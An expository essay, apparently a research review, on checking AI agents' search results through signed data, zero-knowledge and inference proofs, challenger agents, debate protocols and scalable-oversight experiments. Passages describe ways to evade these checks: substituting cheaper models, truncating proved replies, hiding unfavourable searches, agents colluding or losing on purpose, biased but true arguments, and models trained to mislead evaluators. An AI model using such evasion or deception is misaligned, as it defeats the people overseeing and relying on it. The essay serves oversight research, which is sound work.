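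Sellers' willingness to cooperate would depend on their commercial interests. A cheap hall gains from proof that it is the cheapest, and a city directory that earns no commissions loses nothing by signing. A booking site that charges venues for prominent places has less reason to help agents ignore its ranking. Hotels that negotiate, or quote different customers different prices, may not want to commit to one figure. Sellers could also lose money if they signed something containing a mistake.

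For 400 venues, the directory could sign the whole list and let the firm sort it. The tree is worth using when the list is very large or the publisher wants to keep most of it private. A proof for a catalogue of 4.3 million products, like the one in *ComboShoppingBench*, would need only 23 hashes per entry.

### Proving that a solver's answer is optimal

Suppose a travel agency has confidential rates with ten hotels and works out the cheapest way to house the firm's 200 guests. An optimality certificate from linear programming would show that the plan is the cheapest, but the firm would have to see the rates to check it. The agency could instead publish a fingerprint of the rates and prove in zero knowledge, without revealing them, that its plan is optimal for those rates.

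Proving every step of the solver's work would be very slow. Angel and colleagues found that directly translating a solver produced over a million multiplications for a linear program with just three variables and three equations. Their system, Otti, proves only that the certificate passes its checks, regardless of how the solver reached its answer. The agency can therefore use any fast solver.

Otti took between 100 milliseconds and 19 seconds to produce a proof. For linear programs and a related class called semidefinite programs, this was 30 to 40 times as long as solving the problem. Otti also handles some model-fitting problems, where it can check a random part of the data, with a small chance of error. *Spain* (2026) describes a newer system for numerical computation that builds approximation error into the equations and is orders of magnitude faster than the obvious alternatives.

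Like any certificate, the proof covers only the problem as written, so it would still pass if the agency left out a hotel or entered a rate $20 too high. The firm could ask each hotel to sign its rate and have the proof cover the signatures, but a hotel that the agency never contacted would still be missing. Keeping each guest in one hotel may also require a much longer proof, as whole-number problems do.

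### Proving which model ran

A booking company might advertise a strong model but run a cheaper one, and the firm, like the participants in *Project Deal*, might not notice. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the same reason for proving which model answered: a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper one.

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more, and cited a system that needed around 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. In November, Solberg proved a run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, on 4,096 tokens (word fragments) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor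 core can check it in 19 seconds.

An agent reads far more than 4,096 tokens in a long search. At the same rate, a million tokens would cost about $16 and take more than six hours to prove on one graphics processor. That might be acceptable for a conference contract but is hard to justify for one meeting room. Hardware also makes a big difference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that another prover, running on an ordinary processor, proved 57 tokens a minute for a model with under a hundredth as many parameters. At that speed, 4,096 tokens would take 72 minutes.

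Sable has other limitations. Its proof applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding makes a model's output too variable to prove exactly. In Solberg's tests, this version's most likely next token matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

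FlashProve, which Anthropic released the same month, does hide the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. Solberg reports that FlashProve proves about 111 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion for each token. By default, though, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. A booking company could therefore delete a closing sentence in which the agent admitted it hadn't checked 300 venues. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including where it ends.

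Checking only a sample of the computation takes less work but proves less. Anchuri and colleagues have the server fix all the model's internal values with a fingerprint, then reveal the values along a random path from the output back to the input. The client recalculates each value on the path. This takes the server milliseconds instead of minutes and detects a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, but it may miss a small change. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes full proofs for a random sample of a model's layers and tests this on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in one run.

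### What a valid proof can leave out

Suppose the booking company supplies a web proof for every page the agent read and a model proof for everything it wrote. The agent may still have skipped the second booking site, because the proofs cover only what it did. The firm can detect missing pages only if it knows which ones to expect. If it names 400 venues and asks for a notarised page for each, it can count the missing pages, but it can't tell whether the agent missed a venue that nobody named.

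A host can also show only part of a genuine record, which is called *selective disclosure*. Web proofs are designed to allow this so that a host can show a price without revealing its password. But a host could also show a hire fee of $1,700 and hide the line saying that tax and equipment are extra. The firm should therefore state in advance which parts of each page it needs to see.

Hiding whole searches is harder to prevent. Suppose the company earns a commission from Harbour Hall, and its agent picks that hall in one search out of ten. If the company runs 20 searches, there is an 88% chance that the agent picks Harbour Hall in at least one of them. The company can then submit that search with valid proofs and never mention the other 19. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in VET.

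With Sable, the company can't get a different reply by rerunning the same prompt, because the client supplies a number that determines all the model's random choices. But a new search may load the pages at a different time or in a different order, which changes the prompt and may change the reply. An outside recorder could help by registering each search before the first page loads and telling the firm how many searches the company started. The company would have to explain any it didn't finish, but it could still run practice searches under another customer's name.

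Cryptographic proofs also don't improve the agent's judgement. Every wrong choice that GPT-5.4 Mini made in Gupta's experiment could have come with a valid proof that the model made it.

### Do "proof of execution" designs fill the gaps?

Several recent designs are meant to make an agent's actions provable. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) proposes one for regulated businesses such as brokers. A contract lists what the agent may do, and a gateway allows or refuses each action. A recorder signs every event and includes the previous event's fingerprint, so nobody can change or remove an event without breaking the chain. A checker then confirms that the gateway authorised every action with an outside effect, that no refused action went ahead, and that the saved inputs match their fingerprints. In the paper's example, an agent looks up a share's price over two weeks, and the check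 fails if someone later swaps in different prices.

This would stop the booking company from doctoring the log afterwards, as long as an independent party kept the recorder's signing key. In a small prototype, the checks added little time, about 2.7 milliseconds for a simple task and 4.4% for a batch of simultaneous ones.

The design does much less about the other gaps. Its guarantee assumes that the log is complete, which for Rhodes and Kang means that it records every lasting change and outside effect. A search the agent never made has no effect to record, so the log can be complete without it. The rules also require a single starting authorisation within each log, but they don't limit how many logs the company may create before it submits one. No rule tests whether the agent chose well. An agent that opened one venue page and booked that venue would pass if the contract allowed it. Rhodes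 and Kang don't claim otherwise, since they aim to prove that actions were authorised and that the record is intact, but a customer could easily read more into the name.

Zhou's design ties an agent's certificate to its exact model and list of tools, so the certificate stops working if either changes. The agents in a transaction also keep a signed, chained record of their dealings. To test whether the declared model ran, a verifier replays some of its steps from the saved inputs. As with random venues, 59 clean replays give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the steps would differ. But a replay repeats the queries the agent made, so an agent that always ignores the city directory will ignore it again and pass.

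*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of an agent that buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. The system it describes proves that the buying agent ran the registered code and was controlled by the right person. Zhou objects that an agent can acquire new tools without changing that code. Even without this problem, the proof would not show whether another shop had the same laptop for $200 less.

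## Asking a second agent to find something better

A second agent might find a cheaper laptop in another shop, which none of those proofs would do, and anyone can see which of two prices is lower. A *challenger* is an agent that is rewarded only if it beats the first agent's choice. One better option is enough to refute the claim that the first choice was best, so the firm has to compare only two venues, however many the agents searched.

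The challenger has to do the searching instead of the firm. Pricing the 300 venues that the first agent listed as "not checked" costs about $30, at ten cents each.

### A challenge for the meeting room

The firm could run the challenge like this:

1. It sends the same request to two agents. By 5 p.m. on Wednesday, each returns one venue with a written quote, and neither sees the other's choice.
2. The firm reveals both choices. The agent with the cheaper venue now has to defend it, and the other becomes the challenger.
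3. Until 5 p.m. on Thursday, the challenger may name a cheaper venue or point out a fault in the leading one. The defender may answer, but may not swap its venue for another.
4. The firm checks the point on which the agents still disagree, then confirms the winner's price, dates and access with the venue.
5. The defender gets the fee if its venue survives. Otherwise the challenger gets it.

Suppose the first agent proposes Harbour Hall at $2,600 and the second proposes Mill House at $2,380. The first agent objects that the Mill House quote leaves out equipment, which costs $120 a day and would raise the total to $2,620. The second replies that Mill House includes equipment in two-day bookings. The firm can settle this by calling Mill House. If equipment is included, Mill House is the better option because the $220 saving is more than the $150 tolerance. If it isn't, Harbour Hall is only $20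 cheaper, so the firm can book either.

The call matters because an agent rewarded for finding a better venue could earn the reward by inventing one. The first choices are sealed so that neither agent can copy the other's. If both then pick Harbour Hall, their agreement is some evidence in its favour.

The firm learns more from a failed challenge when the challenger is good at finding better options. Say the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that some venue is more than $150 cheaper. If the challenger would find such a venue 80% of the time, its failure lowers that chance to 17%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%.

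The firm can estimate the challenger's success rate with decoys. It tells the challenger that the first agent chose a $2,900 hall, when the firm already knows of one for $2,500, and checks whether the challenger finds a cheaper hall. The test is too easy if dozens of venues cost less than the decoy.

### Alaska or Bali

The procedure adapts *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents argue and a human judge picks the winner, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Debate is part of *scalable oversight*, the study of how a weaker overseer can reliably evaluate a more capable system's work.

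In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and an agent called Alice answers "Alaska". In OpenAI's version, Alice has done the research on someone's behalf, and that person can't easily tell whether Alaska is the best choice. A second agent, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The argument continues until one agent sees no way to change the judge's mind and gives up. The judge only has to decide whether the passport would come in time, without reviewing every destination.

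If the judge can reliably rank any two destinations, two statements are enough. Whenever a better destination than Alice's exists, Bob can name it and win, so Alice can win only by starting with the best one. She also can't switch to Hawaii after hearing "Bali", because Bali has already refuted Alaska. (The person can still go to Hawaii.)

In a small experiment by Irving and his co-authors, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing a few pixels to a judge, which was also a program. The lying program did much better when it could change its false answer during the exchange, which is a practical reason to make agents commit to an answer.

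### What a judge can settle with help

A judge alone can settle only questions it can solve itself. If one agent supplies an answer with a certificate, the judge can also settle questions in NP. Adding a challenger lets it settle questions of the form "is there an option that no other option beats?" For example, a proof that a tour is the shortest may be far too long to check, but anyone can add up the lengths of two tours and compare them. If a challenger with unlimited computing power wants to win and can't produce a shorter tour, no shorter tour exists.

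More rounds let the judge settle harder questions. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are actually 78,498. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half and gives a count for each part. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and that one number.

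Irving and colleagues show that perfect play can settle any question in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly an enormous amount of time.

The judge can decide after reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation and Bob points to one faulty step. For a calculation with about a million simple steps, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob means and three give that step's two inputs and its result. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size for everything that this kind of debate can efficiently decide.

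These results assume that both debaters can compute anything and always find the best argument, that the judge gets the last small point right, and that the debaters can't fake the evidence for it. Irving and colleagues note that two agents can't usefully debate the result of a coin flip that nobody reveals. The firm can check a venue's price with a phone call, but whether the room will be noisy on 14 April is more like the hidden coin flip.

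Debate also depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and experiments with human and AI judges have since tested parts of it.

### When nobody can locate the mistake

Real agents have limited computing power, so an honest debater may know that its opponent is wrong but be unable to show where. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a form of debate in which the honest side needs not much more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. With a long legal contract, for example, a person would read a few sentences instead of the whole document.

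The drawback is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For the meeting room, she must write a table with 400 totals. The challenger points to one wrong row, and the firm calls that venue. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-readable version of an AI's reasoning can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

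Alice can shorten it by stating a few broad subclaims and expanding only the one that Bob disputes, but this leads to *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a large number is the product of two big primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but finding a factor is so hard that encryption systems rely on the difficulty. He therefore knows that one of her subclaims is false but can't tell which.

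The same thing could happen with venues. Say the tourist office reports that someone hired a suitable room last month for $2,100 in total, but doesn't name the room. Alice splits the city into quarters and claims that none of them has a room that cheap. Bob has to guess which quarter to dispute, then which part of that quarter, and so on. After four splits, there is about one chance in 256 that the area he has chosen contains the room.

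In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of requiring him to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

If Bob knows only that one quarter contains the cheap room, he gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. Alice can't find the room either, so she will probably pick a quarter that doesn't have it, and Bob's estimate for that quarter will be off by 25 percentage points. If she splits that quarter into four without knowing more, his estimate in the next round will be off by about 6 points. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

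This makes an honest Alice's task harder. Suppose no venue is cheaper than hers, and she makes a subclaim for each of the other 399 that it is no cheaper. Bob can say that exactly one of those venues is cheaper but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each subclaim a 99.75% chance of being true. Each probability is almost right, so Alice gains almost nothing by correcting any of them, yet together they imply that her conclusion is false.

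Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore require *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Alice loses if she can't find a stable argument for her claim, even if the claim is true. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

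### Why "nothing is better" is the hardest claim to debate

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol (Li, Xun and colleagues, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*). Alice again splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to a few mistakes, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

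Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 research papers support some conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 entries are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. Li and colleagues call the inverse of this chance the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, which here is about 4. If Alice lists only 50 papers, a single false entry would overturn her majority, so Bob would have to check all 50, and the sensitivity is 50.

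When an argument has several levels, Bob's chance of following a mistake all the way down is the product of his chances at each level. With a sensitivity of 4 at each of three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and about 190 debates have a 95% chance. Reading every paper-sized subclaim at the bottom of the argument would take about 970,000 checks.

No such reduction in checks is possible for the claim that no venue beats Harbour Hall. One cheaper venue among the other 399 would make the claim false, so its sensitivity is 399. Li and colleagues prove a lower limit on the checks needed, which shows that no other protocol of this kind can do substantially better on any given problem. They therefore call their protocol instance-optimal. To be right 95% of the time, whether or not a cheaper venue exists, a checker needs answers to about 360 of the 399 separate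 yes-or-no questions, one for each other venue.

The limit includes the challenger's checks as well as the judge's. The firm may need only one phone call, but the challenger must price most of the list unless it has a shortcut, such as a signed catalogue sorted by price. Without one, 360 checks at ten cents each cost $36, which is too little to justify giving up.

A weaker claim is easier to debate. "Fewer than 20 venues are cheaper" is false only if at least 20 of the 399 venues are cheaper. Its sensitivity is therefore about 20, and if the claim is false, one random check has at least a 5% chance of exposing it. This is why 59 random checks were enough to test a claim to be in the top 5%.

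The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. In the 2025 version, Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice argues, and it wins on average over many questions. In the 2026 version, each debater does best by honestly following the rules, whatever the other does, and this holds for every question. Both versions assume that an honest Alice can answer her own subclaims, that everyone accepts how the subclaims combine, and that the person's final judgement is correct, which is a strong assumption for a subclaim like "this room is pleasant".

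### True statements can still steer the firm

Even a debate that ends with the right answer can serve someone else's interests. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is unsafe by choosing evidence that also suggests the owner neglected its maintenance. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a belief about the owner that nobody examined.

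They also describe a search in which an agent has to return any acceptable item from a list with two halves. If it looks slightly more often in the first half, it will return items from that half more often, though every item it returns is acceptable. An agent choosing a venue for the firm could use the same freedom. If three venues are within $150 of the cheapest, it could always pick the one that belongs to a particular hotel chain. It could raise true objections to the other two, for instance that one is beside a tram line, and never mention the building work next to the chain's hotel.

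In a mathematical version of debate, Holland and colleagues show that a debater can bias each of its estimates by too little for its opponent to challenge, and these small biases add up over many rounds. As a partial remedy, they let the opponent also challenge a consistent bias across a series of estimates. Under this rule, an unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose estimates are biased enough wins less than 1% of the time. The rule gives the judge more to check and covers only the kind of bias they studied.

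The firm can similarly record which acceptable venues each agent picks. It can also ask the challenger for facts that the defender left out, even when they wouldn't change the decision.

### Paying only the agent that wins

Economists have studied competing agents without assuming that any of them is honest. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023) describe several agents that each find some options and propose one or more to a principal. The principal picks one option, and only the agent that proposed it gains anything.

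Suppose one agent has found halls at $2,300, $2,550 and $2,900, and earns more commission on the expensive ones. Its rival's cheapest find is $2,600. If the first agent knows this, it will propose the $2,550 hall, the most expensive one that still wins. The firm pays $250 more than it needed to, but much less than $2,900. Hajiaghayi and his co-authors prove the general result that when the agents know each other's finds, the principal gets something at least as good as the second-best agent's best option.

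Unlike setting an acceptance threshold, this method doesn't require the firm to know how prices are distributed. Say two agents each find ten offers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. If the firm takes the better proposal, it gets at least 86.6 on average, compared with 95.2 if it could see all 20 offers. With five such agents, it gets at least 95.6 on average, compared with 98.0 if it could see all 50.

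Competition helps little when one agent is much better than the rest. If the rival's cheapest hall costs $4,000, the first agent can propose the $2,900 one and still win. In the worst such cases, even a principal that knows the distribution can guarantee itself only half the value of a perfect search. Kleinberg and Kleinberg had already shown that a principal can guarantee that much with a single agent.

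The guarantee also depends on the agents knowing what they have to beat, which sealed choices hide. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases in which agents without this knowledge all propose the options that are worst for the principal, and none gains by changing only its own proposal.

The firm could instead announce the lowest total so far and let any agent undercut it, until none does. An agent that wants the fee will keep bidding while it has a cheaper option, so the bidding shouldn't stop above the runner-up's best price. But the firm then learns less from agreement between the agents. It should let them bid openly if it mainly worries about commissions, and seal their choices if it mainly worries about careless searching.

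Adding agents can help even when they don't compete much. *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2025) shows that the principal's result approaches the best possible as the number of agents grows, largely for reasons other than direct competition. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, this holds for agents with similar sets of options, even when they don't know what the others have found. Presumably more agents bring more candidates, so the principal can set a higher standard and still expect a candidate to meet it.

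### When a failed challenge means little

Three failed challenges may be no stronger evidence than one, because the challengers may all miss the same options. Suppose again that there is a 50% chance that a much cheaper venue exists, and that each of three challengers would find it half the time. Three failures lower the chance to 11% if the searches are independent, but only to 33%, the same as one failure, if the challengers all miss the same venues.

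The clearest reason two agents might miss the same option is that they share a source, such as an index that leaves out church halls. Two copies of one model are also likely to misread the same page in the same way. Different models can share a tendency too. For example, the three models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop all favoured the top row. A little-known venue that the first agent missed is also more likely than most to be missed by the second.

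Agents may also lose on purpose. In debate as Irving and colleagues designed it, one side's win is the other's loss, so the two sides gain nothing by cooperating. When agents earn commissions, both can gain by cooperating. Suppose an expensive hall pays $300 per booking and a cheap one pays $100. If two booking agencies compete honestly and each wins half the time with the cheap hall, each averages $50 per booking. If they take turns proposing the expensive hall and never challenge each other, each averages $150.

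Two agents run by the same company don't need to take turns, since the company collects the commission either way. Copies of one model might start taking turns without exchanging a message, because each can predict what the other will do. The firm hiring them can make this harder by hiding who the rival is and by sometimes hiring a challenger for a single booking. That challenger has no future turns to lose, so even a modest bounty gives it a reason to win.

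### Choosing a challenger that differs

The best challenger is the one that finds what the first agent misses, which may not be the best searcher overall. The firm can test challengers on venues it already knows. Suppose it knows 20 good venues, and the first agent missed six of them. Challenger A misses only four, but the first agent missed all four too. Challenger B misses eight, but the first agent found seven of those. The firm should choose B, because B and the first agent together miss only one venue, while A and the first agent together miss four.

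Twenty venues give only a rough estimate, but this much overlap would be unlikely by chance. If the stronger searcher's misses were unrelated to the first agent's, all four would be among the first agent's six only about once in 320 tries.

If the firm can't run such a test, it should start by giving the second agent different sources, since a model can't compare venues that are missing from its sources. After that, it can choose a model from a different developer and have it start with the list of "not checked" venues. It should also ask who pays the second agent's provider, because a provider that earns a commission from Harbour Hall has little reason to have its agent look for a replacement.

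## How well a weaker judge can evaluate the answer

When one venue costs $220 less than another, anyone can see which is cheaper. The choice is harder when the quotes are equal and one agent argues that Harbour Hall has the better atmosphere while the other argues for Mill House, because a phone call can't settle the disagreement. Research designs and legal strategies are harder still to judge, because the person choosing often knows less about the subject than the agent does. Researchers in scalable oversight have tested how well people and weaker AI models judge in such cases.

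### People follow an adviser that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had psychology students answer 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students got about half of them right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot and answered again after each conversation. The chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had instructions to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, it argued only for right answers with some students and only for wrong ones with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

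Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose chatbot had always been right ended up agreeing with its answer, compared with 61% of those whose chatbot had always been wrong. Among students who never learned the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%, so the chatbot's four earlier wrong answers made almost no difference to whether they agreed with it.

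The fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, which makes persuasion easy. In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues used a question that each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. When students got no feedback, a chatbot that had always been wrong talked 48% of them out of the right answer. A message that only named the wrong answer was much less effective than a conversation, so most of the effect seems to have come from the chatbot's arguments.

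The firm gets very little feedback of this kind. It finds out what Harbour Hall is like, but not what Mill House would have been like. Similarly, a client who loses a lawsuit doesn't learn whether another strategy would have won. A booking agent presumably hasn't been told to mislead the firm, but an honest mistake could be just as hard for the firm to notice.

### What the 2024 experiments found

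Debate between two agents is supposed to help by giving the judge both sides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges did better after a debate than after hearing one persuasive adviser when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found that debate beat a single adviser, but that adviser was easy to beat because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate wasn't significantly better than letting the judge answer alone without the text.

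Training can make the judge's task harder. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on human approval learned to make even wrong answers persuasive to evaluators. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On one task, these models' explanations were so unconvincing that people often marked themselves unsure. An agent trained on customer ratings might have learned to write appealing descriptions of mediocre rooms.

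### One criticism helps if the judge checks it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the benefit of debate shrank when the judge could also read the text. In the paper's own experiment, a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged solutions with only the first model's defence. Neither copy of the strong model had to argue for an assigned answer.

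The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Elasky and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy on correct solutions with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
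|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two results could easily be due to chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and we can't tell whether the critic's skill or the judge's testing mattered more, because both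 were lacking in the same two pairs.

A judge can benefit from specific objections to a solution even if it can't solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles, but it could check a specific objection against the examples in the puzzle. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions.

Further argument added almost nothing, as the judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they saw the full exchange or only the opening statements. The firm could therefore ask a second agent for one written criticism of Harbour Hall and spend its time checking that. Someone can check on a map whether trams run past the windows, but there is much less to check if the critic says that the room feels cold and corporate. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also help with subjective questions like this, but they tested only tasks with definite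 answers.

### When the advisers agree with each other

Two agents could try to settle their disagreement before the judge sees it, instead of arguing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two strong models answer expert-level exam questions and look for the source of their disagreement. In each of up to five rounds, a model could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A much weaker model then read the exchange and gave its own answer. In the debate version, neither strong model could change its answer.

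The questions came from three collections, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept 620 cases in which exactly one of the two strong models started with the right answer. The results in the table are averages over two pairs of advisers, two weak judges and the three collections.

| Help the judge received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
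| Two advisers writing separately | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Cooperative discussion beat debate by 12.9 points. In every case, one of the two advisers was right, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. On average, the debates narrowed the judges' options to two but did not help them choose between those two.

The judges also added little to the cooperative discussions. In the results reported for one judge, GPT-4o-mini, the advisers agreed in 607 cases, and the judge adopted their answer in 605. The 62.1% score therefore mostly measures how often the advisers agreed on the right answer. Following the better adviser in each pair without discussion would have scored 64.6%, although a user would have to know which adviser was better.

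The benefit of discussion also depended on the advisers. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, discussion scored 67.6%, compared with 54.6% for separate advice. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, separate advice did better, at 59.3% to 56.5%. In a test with stronger judges, debate did slightly better than discussion, perhaps because those judges could follow the arguments.

All of this assumes the advisers are trying to find the right answer. If two agents discuss the venues and then both recommend Harbour Hall, the firm should ask which venue each chose before the discussion. If they started with different venues, their agreement may only mean that one gave way.

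### How far a judge can fall behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and its opponent grows. They had up to 14 models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. The overseer judged a debate, looked for the liar in the party game Mafia, looked for malicious code hidden in a program, or tried to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company.

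Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If an overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. For each game, the study compared a model's rating as a player with its general ability, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers. It then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general ability was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

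| Game | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Success rates fall as the gap in ability between the judge and the agent widens. Debate levels off near 50%, which is much higher than the other methods but about what a judge would get by guessing.

These figures already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The chain fails if any check fails. Suppose an overseer would beat an equally able opponent 91% of the time, and an extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each check succeeds 76% of the time, so both succeed 58% of the time. With two intermediate models, all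 three checks succeed 56% of the time, so a chain can help, but adding links soon stops helping.

The 400-point figures are also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. All the models are old by now, and each set of debate questions had only 20. More usefully for a firm, more capable judges did better on most of the debate questions, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. If the firm can afford only one strong model for a debate, it should probably make that model the judge.

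### Reviewing an answer in small checks

The firm can't tell from an average success rate how likely it is to accept a particular false claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a way to limit that chance. A person questions a model through a series of checks, each with a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says. One failed check ends the review, and the person accepts the claim only after it has passed enough checks. Clarifying questions don't count as checks.

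One of their examples uses a fast method for checking arithmetic that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the firm is planning 20 events and considering 20 venues. For each of 20 items, it knows how many each event needs and what each venue charges. The agent returns a table of 400 total costs, one for each event at each venue. Recalculating them all takes 8,000 multiplications.

Instead, the firm can toss a coin for each venue and keep the venues whose coin lands heads. For each item, it adds up the prices at those venues. It then multiplies these sums by the quantities each event needs, which takes only 400 multiplications, and adds up the products for each event. Each result should equal the sum of the agent's totals for that event at the same venues.

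Suppose the agent's total for the seventh event at Mill House is wrong. Whatever the other coins show, including Mill House changes the difference between the two sums for that event. The sums can therefore agree for at most one result of Mill House's coin, so a false table passes the check at most half the time. It passes five such checks at most 1/32 of the time, or about 3%.

People make mistakes, so the calculation needs another number. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes the false claim, so its chance of passing one check is at most

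1 − c(1 − q).

In the worst case for a true claim, every botched check rejects it. If the model always supplies what the person asks for, a true claim passes all n checks with a probability of at least cⁿ. The table applies this to checks like the one above, where q is ½, for a firm that wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time.

| Chance of doing a check correctly | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
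|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 80% | 6 | 26% |

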